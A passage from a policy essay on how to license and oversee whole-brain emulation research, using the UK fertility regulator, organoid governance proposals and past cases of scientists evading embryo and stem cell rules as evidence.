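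A near-perfect approval rate could mean that the committee approves whatever it sees, or that teams don't submit projects they expect to fail. The HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026), a set of board papers, gives some evidence of scrutiny. In May 2026 the committee approved all six research items, but it had previously postponed two of them to ask for more information. It gave the new projects one-year licences and the renewals three years. In an earlier case, the committee let Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute edit the genes of embryos, but the HFEA barred any editing until a research ethics committee had also approved it. Refusal counts leave out these delays and conditions, so an emulation authority should also publish how often it delays, limits or changes a project.

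**Independence and expertise.** Eight of the 12 members at the authority's May 2026 board meeting were lay people. The authority publishes its committee papers and minutes and puts recordings of board meetings online. When its committees consider a new genetic test for embryos, an independent specialist advises them. Similarly, an emulation panel with a lay majority could make the decision, advised by a neuroscientist from outside the project who has no vote.

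The HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026) lists 88 staff, operating income of £6.8 million, and 136 active clinics and research establishments. About 85 per cent of the authority's funding comes from fees and bank interest, and most of the rest from the government. HFEA (2024) gives application fees of only £500 for a small research project and £750 for one that creates embryonic stem cells, so charges on fertility treatment almost certainly subsidise research oversight.

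When the HFEA proposed raising its research fee from £200 to £6,000, scientists said the increase would stifle their work, according to The Scientist's *UK stem cell research at risk*. Emulation research has no fertility patients to share the cost, so a handful of laboratories would have to pay any fees that covered it in full. A government that wanted an emulation authority would therefore have to pay for most of it. Depending on fees is also risky, as the HFEA went into deficit in 2025–26 partly because there were fewer fertility treatments than expected.

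Licensing can delay research. Clinics and laboratories waited an average of 60 working days between an inspection and the licensing decision in 2025–26, well within the authority's 80-day target. But a small committee can easily fall behind. Applications to the authority to test embryos for new conditions rose from 45 to 84 in a year, and it processed only 34 per cent of them within its target of 60 working days. An emulation authority could face a similar surge in applications whenever somebody published a new connectome.

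### Waiting for Parliament

Changing the law takes much longer than deciding a case. Eighteen months after the authority proposed a 28-day embryo limit, the King's Speech, which announces the government's planned legislation, did not mention the authority's proposals for reform. There is also still no regulatory framework for embryo models, though according to HFEA (2025) the chief executive has attended events on possible stages towards one.

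The Act avoids this problem in its rules on embryo testing, which set out the purposes for which clinics may test and leave a committee of the authority to decide which conditions are serious enough to qualify. The committee has approved more than 2,000 conditions without returning to Parliament, and is now reviewing the list because better treatments may mean that some no longer qualify. An emulation statute could likewise have the legislature decide the principles and any outright ban, and the authority maintain the list of species, brain regions and fidelity tests that trigger each gate.

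This arrangement is less reassuring than the 14-day limit was, since a committee could loosen a trigger that the public thought was fixed. The authority could reduce the damage by publishing its reasons and giving notice of any change. The legislature could also keep any decision about copying human brains for itself.

### What the Asilomar conference found wrong

Participants at the 2025 conference on organoids thought no one was watching the field as a whole, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, but they did not propose a licensing authority. Each university committee reviews only the protocols that researchers at its own institution submit. National academies write reports only when somebody pays for them, and the US academies may never write another on organoids. Societies revise their guidelines too slowly, and several participants doubted that sentience fell within the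 ISSCR's expertise.

Heritable genome editing, which changes DNA that children would inherit, is a recent example of attention fading. Several organisations studied it from 2015. Their guidance overlapped without fully agreeing, none of them was clearly responsible for monitoring the subject, and few if any still follow it continuously.

Seven working groups then designed alternatives, and their principles largely agreed. They wanted an international system, with authority spread across regions instead of concentrated in the West. It should include patients, ethicists, funders and people from different religious traditions as well as scientists. It should be transparent, simple to deal with, quick to respond and funded from several sources. It should also acknowledge where experts disagree, and neither ban work on speculation nor assume that worrying capacities will never emerge.

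One group suggested a permanent advisory service that local committees could consult about difficult cases. This would suit emulation well, because few universities will review enough projects to build their own expertise.

The groups generally preferred guidance to binding rules. Journals could demand proof of ethics review, funders could make compliance a condition of grants, and societies could make it a condition of membership. Some participants thought the new body should recommend regulation if guidance failed but not become a regulator itself, so that it would stay flexible and attract less political pressure.

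Their list of ways the system could fail includes too much bureaucracy, too little support from scientists or the public, a shortage of money, nobody suitable to run it, and needless delay to ethical research. It omits approving an experiment that should have been stopped, and never hearing about one. The omission is understandable for organoids in a dish, which most experts think feel nothing. For a mouse emulation, these would be the most serious failures, and a body that can only advise would struggle to prevent them.

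### Chomanski's case for competition

The philosopher Bartek Chomanski distrusts a single central body for a different reason. Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a hidden device that lets a man named Balthasar alter the child's personality or kill the child at the press of a button. Accepting the offer would be harmless among perfectly just people and monstrous among sadists. In the real world, whether it is acceptable depends on what stops Balthasar from abusing his power.

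A regulator could limit an operator's power over an emulation, but Chomanski argues that regulators are also imperfect people who may serve their own interests or lack the knowledge to help. Interest groups could capture a licensing body, especially if money or prestige depended on its decisions. He also cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. Voters are unlikely to correct a regulator's failures, because most know little about policy and might not care about emulations.

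He therefore proposes competition. Humanlike emulations could work, earn money and pay an agency to protect them, switching to another if it served them badly. Agencies would have a commercial reason to look for mistreated emulations, since each one would be a potential customer. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so countries would compete for their taxes by treating them well.

Emulation will start with animals, and Chomanski concedes that the proposal probably would not work for them, because an emulated mouse cannot choose an agency or sign a contract. His fallback of letting outsiders sue on an animal's behalf needs a court and a law against abuse, which are also central institutions.

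Human emulations would be better placed to use such a market, but they would need help to enter it. An operator who controlled a copy's hardware could also control its earnings and messages, so some authority would first have to guarantee the copy's access to both. Switching would also be difficult, because an emulation that moved to another country as a file would leave a copy behind unless the old operator deleted it, and that copy would be no safer than before.

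Competition among agencies also helps protect emulations only if the emulations pay the agencies. If laboratories paid, reviewers might compete to be lenient. Chomanski warns that countries might similarly define abuse narrowly to attract research, and says he is not sure how to solve this problem.

His suspicion of monopoly is still useful. The HFEA takes most of its income from the clinics it regulates, the kind of incentive that worries him. It also relies on others to alert it to problems, and in 2025–26 whistleblowing, complaints and other regulatory concerns led to 11 extra inspections. An emulation authority could have the sole power to license while others had the right to see its records, report abuse and challenge its decisions in court. If several accredited panels shared the reviewing, the authority should assign projects to them, so that no team could choose its own panel.

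### Who could do it for emulation?

The table applies the seven tests to five candidates. The ratings are rough judgments and assume that each body has a reasonable budget and competent staff.

| Test | New emulation society | Stem cell or animal committees | Funders | National licensing authority | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong | Weak on computing | Can hire it | Can hire it | Can hire it |
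| Independence | Weak | Partial | Partial | Strong with a lay majority | Partial |
| Power to refuse | None | Strong, if the university grants it | Strong before payment | Strong | None |
| Speed | Fast | Fast on cases | Fast | Moderate on cases, slow on statutes | Slow |
| Reach over private work | Volunteers only | Little | None | Full within one country | Volunteers only |
| Legitimacy | Weak | Partial | Partial | Strong | Varies by country |
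| Money | Cheap but insecure | Universities already pay | Secure | Needs public money | Uncertain |

A new society would be the natural choice to write technical standards, such as what counts as a whole brain or how to run a rewired-network control. But it would be a poor judge of individual projects because nearly every member would know the applicants.

Stem cell and animal committees already exist, and a university could have them review emulation research now. The animal committee is the better choice for a mouse project, since it will already have approved the recordings and will know the experiment. It would need advice on computing, and it would have no authority outside the university.

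Funders would have the most influence over mammalian emulation. Almost anyone can afford to run a fly model, but few organisations could pay for a mouse emulation. If the large public and charitable funders agreed to withhold money until an independent panel approved a project, they could create something close to a licensing system without a statute. A wealthy company could still ignore it, and a funder that had promoted emulation for years might be reluctant to stop its flagship project. Like the departmental panels in the 2024 American policy on dangerous pathogens, the panel should not answer to the project's funder.

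A national licensing authority does best on most of the tests, but the caseload would be too small to justify a new body like the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. If a quick first check cleared the easy cases, reviewing 300 projects a year would take about half of one full-time job, not counting inspections. An existing regulator could take on the work more cheaply. In Britain the Home Office already licenses experiments on living mice, and Parliament could extend those licences to cover what a team later does with the brain map.

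An international body would have the least power to refuse approval. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute notes that the World Health Organization and UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, have global reach but face geopolitical constraints. Such a body could still keep a shared register and agree on definitions, so that "whole-brain" model meant the same thing across countries.

### From a voluntary body to a statute

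Britain has moved from professional self-regulation to a licensing authority. The Warnock committee recommended a statutory body in 1984, but Parliament had not created one by March 1985. So the Medical Research Council, a public funder, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, a professional body, founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority. According to AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, centres submitted specific research proposals, members usually visited them, and the authority then decided whether to grant a licence.

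The voluntary body cost only £82,000 in 1985–86, according to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament. That is perhaps £300,000 in today's money. But it lasted longer than an interim measure should. In October 1989 a minister was still promising legislation "at the earliest opportunity" (Hansard, 1989). The Act passed in 1990, and the HFEA took up its full powers in August 1991, more than six years after the voluntary body began. By February 1994 the HFEA had licensed 44 research projects (Hansard, 1994).

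The Spectator (1986) complained that the professions had rushed into a "legislative vacuum", and that embryo experiments were becoming an accepted part of national life while Parliament did nothing. This is a serious objection to starting with a society, because a voluntary body may make a practice seem normal before the public has decided whether to allow it. But the experiments were already lawful, and without the voluntary body nobody would have reviewed them nationally.

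The British sequence had two advantages that an emulation society would lack, and the society would be much weaker without them. A public inquiry had already recommended a statute, so everyone knew that the voluntary body was temporary. By 1990 the government was calling it the *Interim* Licensing Authority (Hansard, 1990). One of the body's founders also controlled research money.

A better start would be for the main funders and a new society to set up a joint panel while the government announced in advance what would lead it to legislate. The Nuffield Council has asked ministers to prepare options for organoids in a similar way. Three events would each be a good reason:

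- a team announces a funded plan to emulate a whole mammal brain, or to run a model built from human wiring
- a team goes ahead after the panel has refused permission, or refuses to submit its project at all
- the register shows that a large share of closed-loop, whole-brain projects belong to companies that no funder or university can influence

The government should also set a date, perhaps five years away, by which it must either legislate or explain to Parliament why the voluntary panel is enough. Otherwise, the temporary panel could continue for as long as nothing alarming happened, and the first project to emulate a whole mouse brain might start before anyone had the power to refuse it.

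## Could emulation projects avoid review by moving abroad or working outside institutions?

Fly projects can already avoid review. Anyone can download the fly's wiring map and run it at home, and no national authority could stop them. Mammal projects are easier to control, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain and doing so will take a large and conspicuous effort. Once somebody publishes such a map, though, it will be as easy to copy as the fly's. Embryo and stem cell research offer the best evidence of what scientists do when the rules are stricter at home than elsewhere. Most stayed within the law, often by finding new funders or foreign partners, but a few broke it.

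### Working where the rules allow it

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed, because making new ones destroys embryos. Research with private or state money stayed legal, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for the field. A scientist who moved to a Californian laboratory therefore broke no rule. A similar limit applies today. According to the US health department (HHS, 2026), scientists with NIH money may use approved cell lines but may not make new ones from embryos. NIH has also paused approval of further lines.

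A Spanish company, Embryotools, also lawfully chose to work abroad when it collaborated with a clinic in Athens on a fertility trial. The trial tested mitochondrial replacement, which moves the nuclear DNA from a woman's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, a comparison of how countries applied old rules to new reproductive techniques, explains that the company worked in Greece because Spain requires a favourable report from a national commission before anyone tries a new technique. The team suggested that it would apply in Spain after successful trials elsewhere. The Greek regulator and a hospital ethics committee approved the trial, which had 25 participants and led to at least five births.

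The motives behind an experiment on monkey embryos are less clear. Lanese's *First Human–Monkey Chimeras Developed in China* cites a 2019 report in the newspaper El País that Juan Carlos Izpisúa Belmonte of the Salk Institute in California was leading work in China on monkey embryos containing human cells. El País reported that the team had gone there "to avoid legal issues". A collaborator said that, in principle, the work could not be done in Spain (BioEdge's *Spanish and US scientists go to China to create human-monkey chimeras*). When the results came out in 2021, the researchers denied that American law was the reason. They said monkey embryos were expensive and hard to get, and that China had them, according to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

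Both accounts could be true, since the Spanish and American scientists faced different laws. The Chinese laboratory's ethics committee had approved the work. Sixth Tone's *Scientists Create Human-Monkey Hybrids, a Step Closer to Growing Organs* reports that the team stopped after 20 days, partly because the embryos would have started developing nervous systems around day 23. No sanction seems to have followed.

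### Breaking the rules

The first baby conceived with mitochondrial replacement, born in April 2016, is a clearer case of evasion. John Zhang, a fertility doctor, carried out the procedure in New York and shipped the embryo to his clinic's branch in Mexico, where his team transferred it to the mother. He said Mexico had "no rules". In *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques, Scientific Tourism, and the Global Politics of Science*, Chan, Palacios‐González and Medina Arellano (2017) reply that Mexico regulates both medical research and assisted reproduction, and that the team may have broken its research rules. But two of them concluded elsewhere that Mexican law probably could not apply to the procedure itself, because it took place in New York.

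American law could apply to it. In a letter to Zhang, the FDA (2017), which regulates medicines in the United States, said that the embryo counted as a drug and a biological product, and that he had exported it without meeting any of the exemptions. The agency asked what he would do to prevent a repeat, but it named no penalty and took no further action.

The ban on FDA review of such trials doesn't explain why Zhang went abroad. Congress has barred the FDA from accepting applications for them since December 2015, but a baby born in April 2016 must have been conceived earlier in 2015, when he could still have applied. He didn't ask the FDA for a meeting about a trial until late April 2016, months after the transfer.

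He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, evaded review without leaving China. He forged ethics documents, according to China Daily, and investigators said he had raised the money himself and deliberately avoided supervision (KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*). Most reports suggest the doctors who transferred the embryos did not know he had edited them. A court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. The charge was practising medicine illegally, because no criminal law covered the editing. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

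That was the heaviest penalty in any of these cases, and it came after three children had been born. The forgery also showed that a signed form is weak evidence of a committee's approval. According to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule*, China responded with draft rules requiring outside or higher-level review of ethically contentious projects. An emulation authority could ask the committee directly whether it approved a project.

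Other operators have sold unproven treatments openly. Zhang's company worked with a clinic in Kyiv that offered a form of mitochondrial replacement for about $8,000 to Ukrainians and $15,000 to foreigners, in what it described as a clinical trial. The group's preliminary data showed no benefit for older women. The clinic said a professional society and the health ministry had approved the work. But Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences did not give its own ethical approval until nearly two years after the first birth, and no sanction is on record.

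Clinics selling unproven stem cell treatments have also stayed where they were and argued that the rules did not apply to them. U.S. Stem Cell Clinic in Florida claimed that injecting patients with cells from their own fat was a surgical procedure exempt from drug regulation. A federal court rejected the argument in 2019 and ordered the company to stop.

### How often scientists actually move

These cases show what is possible, but not how common it is. *Hard Data* (California Stem Cell Report, 2006) quotes results from a mid-2000s survey of American stem cell scientists by Aaron Levine of Princeton. Heads of stem cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as heads of other biomedical laboratories to have received a foreign job offer in the previous year. But not everyone who receives an offer moves, and a fashionable field attracts offers anyway. Publication records that trace individual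 scientists show at most a brief rise in moves abroad around 2003.

Surveys of intentions probably overstate the risk too. In *Policy driven changes in animal research practices*, a study centred on the Netherlands, most respondents said they would consider moving to another institute, state or country if their research were banned, but people can consider a move without making one. *Multiscale impact of researcher mobility* cites a large study which found that scientists were much less likely to relocate if they had recently won competitive funding or had children in high school.

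Bush's limits on human embryonic stem cell research changed whom American scientists worked with more than where they lived. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,847 papers on these cells with papers from two unrestricted fields. American scientists contributed to 34 per cent of the embryonic papers, about the same as their share of the other fields, so the limits had no clear effect on how much they published. But from 2002 to 2010, American embryonic stem cell researchers worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

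Analyses disagree about whether the total was affected, and one estimate put American output 35 to 40 per cent below what it would otherwise have been. But they agree about how scientists responded. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, found that work after 2003 came mainly from elite American institutions and from scientists with foreign partners. The pattern was clearest among researchers making new cell lines, the work that Bush's policy targeted. They collaborated with partners in more permissive countries, then returned to partners in countries with rules more like America's as conditions at home improved (*Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*).

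An emulation team facing a strict national gate would therefore be more likely to find a foreign partner than to emigrate.

### What has to cross the border

Zhang needed an egg donor, a skilled laboratory, a clinic in another country and a patient willing to travel. He also had to send a physical embryo across a border, so the FDA could object to the export. Every further attempt would have needed more eggs.

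An emulation project needs heavy equipment only until the map is finished. A team could record from mice and map their brains at home with full approval from its animal care committee, then send the files to a partner abroad, who would run the emulation and return the results. Or the team might do without a partner by renting a foreign server and running the emulation from its own office. A law that applied only to computers inside the country would not cover either arrangement.

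Working outside institutions is even easier than moving abroad. The people who got fly brain models to play video games in 2026 didn't need a laboratory, employer or grant. Biologists working alone can't do anything comparable with human embryos, because they would have to get the embryos from a clinic.

A published map also remains usable after the rules change. If a government tightened its law on mouse emulation five years after a map's release, existing downloads would still work.

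### Where control is still possible

The ratings in this table are rough judgments about how well each point would work as a place to require review.

| Point of control | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Lost, because running a model costs almost nothing | Strong | Strong |
| Brain tissue | None | Weak, because laboratories can breed mice | Strong, through donors and tissue banks |
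| Scanning equipment | Lost, because the maps exist | Strong for now | Strong for now |
| Data release | Lost | Strong until the first full release | Strong until the first full release or leak |
| Computing | Lost | Weak for simple models | Strong for now |

Cost is the best control on mouse emulation projects. Mapping all of a mouse's neurons would cost more than $70 billion at today's prices, so nobody will attempt it until the price falls a long way. Even then, so few organisations could afford it that a regulator could identify them all.

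Scanning is visible for a similar reason, since imaging a whole mouse brain would occupy many electron microscopes for a long time. This control may weaken because some laboratories now swell brain tissue until an ordinary light microscope can trace its wiring, and light microscopes are widely available.

Controls on computing are weaker than they look. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a few high-end graphics cards could run a simplified mouse brain in real time, though storing all the connections would take more cards. A small company could afford that. Cloud providers could watch for human-scale runs, which need thousands of processors, but a mouse run would not stand out from ordinary AI jobs.

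Building an emulation is therefore cheap once the expensive work of mapping the brain is done. For a mouse, reviewers need to act when the funder pays for the map and when the team decides whether to publish it. Once the map is published, anyone could build an emulation from it without review, as is already the case for the fly.

### Conditions on money and publication

Funders can act at the first of these moments. *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras* reports that in some places funding rules have effectively prevented research on human-animal mixtures that the law would have allowed. But when the NIH stopped funding some of this work, the Salk Institute still produced pig fetuses containing human cells, largely with money from private foundations. The American dual-use rules can also miss privately funded research.

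Wealthy investors who fund gene-editing companies could also pay for a mouse brain emulation. *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) reports that Preventive, a San Francisco company funded by technology executives including Sam Altman of OpenAI, has been working towards the birth of a gene-edited child. It might run experiments in countries that allow them, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*. The company denies this and says it does only pre-clinical research.

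Journals can't prevent this work because, as with dual-use research, they see it only after it is done. Several journals rejected He Jiankui's manuscript, but the gene-edited children had already been born. Researchers would likewise have finished running an unreviewed mouse emulation before a journal saw the paper.

### Releasing a map in stages

A team could publish a coarse map of a mouse brain, showing which regions connect and how strongly. It could keep the full wiring diagram on a controlled server, where approved researchers could search it, trace circuits and run small pieces of it without downloading the whole. A researcher who wanted a complete copy would have to show that a reviewer had approved the planned runs.

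Keeping brain maps on a server and approving who can use them would let most neuroscientists do most of what they want, because studying a circuit does not require running a whole brain. But open maps let outsiders find errors and try ideas that the makers would never have had, and the fly map's value comes partly from that. A server would also need staff and money for decades. The team that made the map could use approval to keep competitors out, so an independent committee should decide who gets access.

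Staged release can fail if somebody leaks the full map or a second group makes and publishes its own. Neither possibility is a reason to publish the first map immediately, because a delay of several years would give regulators time to learn from smaller emulations.

### Rules that follow the researcher

Governments could apply their own rules to their scientists' work abroad, but criminal laws that do this can discourage legitimate collaboration, and prosecutors may struggle to get evidence from another country. After Germany passed its Stem Cell Act in 2002, German scientists feared prosecution at home for joining foreign projects on cell lines that the Act did not allow. In 2008, parliament limited the criminal penalties to work done in Germany.

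A narrower rule would apply to whoever sends the data. A team that made a mouse map under a national licence could share the full version abroad only with partners who accepted an equivalent review. If a partner ran the model without review, the authority could not punish the partner but could suspend the sender's licence, so senders would have good reason to choose partners carefully. Funders and universities could add the same requirement to grants and employment contracts, which would cover researchers who rent foreign servers themselves.

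Chan and colleagues offer a moral argument for putting the duty on the sender. They write that people tend to blame the scientist when something goes wrong in a rich country, but blame the country's regulation when it happens in a poorer one. A duty on the sender would place responsibility with the people who chose to export the work.

### Minimum standards between countries

An international treaty would remove the advantage of moving if enough countries joined it. The record in human genetics is mixed. The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights, prohibits changes to the human genome that descendants would inherit. Spain and Greece have ratified it, Britain has not, and Ukraine has signed without ratifying. Even where it applies, lawyers disagree about whether it covers mitochondrial replacement, because it doesn't specify whether mitochondrial DNA counts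 as part of the genome. A treaty on "brain emulation" that didn't define the term would have the same problem.

Shared expectations have sometimes restrained researchers without a treaty. In June 2019 the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to transfer gene-edited embryos to patients. Russia had no law against it. In October, under pressure from abroad, the health ministry reinterpreted a 2012 order on fertility treatment as excluding the procedure and endorsed the World Health Organization's view that it was premature. Rebrikov was disappointed but said he would not go ahead without approval.

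Western regulators should not assume that other countries have no rules. China's 2025 guidelines on organoids and embryo models have binding force despite their name, according to *What counts as an embryo*. For emulation, a modest international agreement might be enough at first. Countries could share a register and definitions, and recognise one another's reviews so that a joint project would not need the same approval twice.

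### Do strict gates push work to worse places?

Opponents of strict national checkpoints argue that the work will happen anyway, somewhere with less protection. Chan and colleagues describe how moving research abroad can harm the host country. Zhang's team did the skilled work in New York, so Mexico gained little expertise. The bad publicity also helped Mexican conservatives who wanted tighter limits, which would restrict local scientists who could not afford to travel. If a mouse emulation project moved abroad, reviewers at home could no longer monitor it, and if the emulation could suffer, there might be nobody responsible for it.

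The stem cell figures partly support this argument. Countries with restrictive laws, such as Germany and Italy, produced 11 per cent of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28 per cent of other stem cell papers over the same years. Strict laws therefore seem to reduce a country's share of the work. But the countries that gained were not generally unregulated. Britain, which Vakili and colleagues count as permissive, had a licensing authority, inspections and prison sentences. Scientists seem to have looked for places that allowed the work rather than places without oversight. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* reports that permissive policy predicted which countries stem cell scientists preferred, but that among American scientists China appealed mainly to members of the Chinese diaspora.

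Supporters of checkpoints can also point out that researchers have generally respected the 14-day rule. The Rockefeller University team ended its 2016 experiment in time although no federal law required it to, and the Nuffield Council's reviewers found no published study from any country that had gone past 14 days.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The record really covers only the years since 2016, and a laboratory that secretly broke the rule would be unlikely to publish. The scientists who complied also had reputations, grants and jobs to protect. A mouse emulation team would probably have all three, since it would need a lot of money and many specialists, but someone running a leaked map at home might have none.

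A checkpoint's design also affects how many teams try to avoid it. The United States bars review of mitochondrial replacement trials, so a team cannot lawfully run one there and must go abroad or give up. A checkpoint that took a few months and approved most careful projects would give teams much less reason to leave, particularly if leaving meant losing their funding and access to the map.
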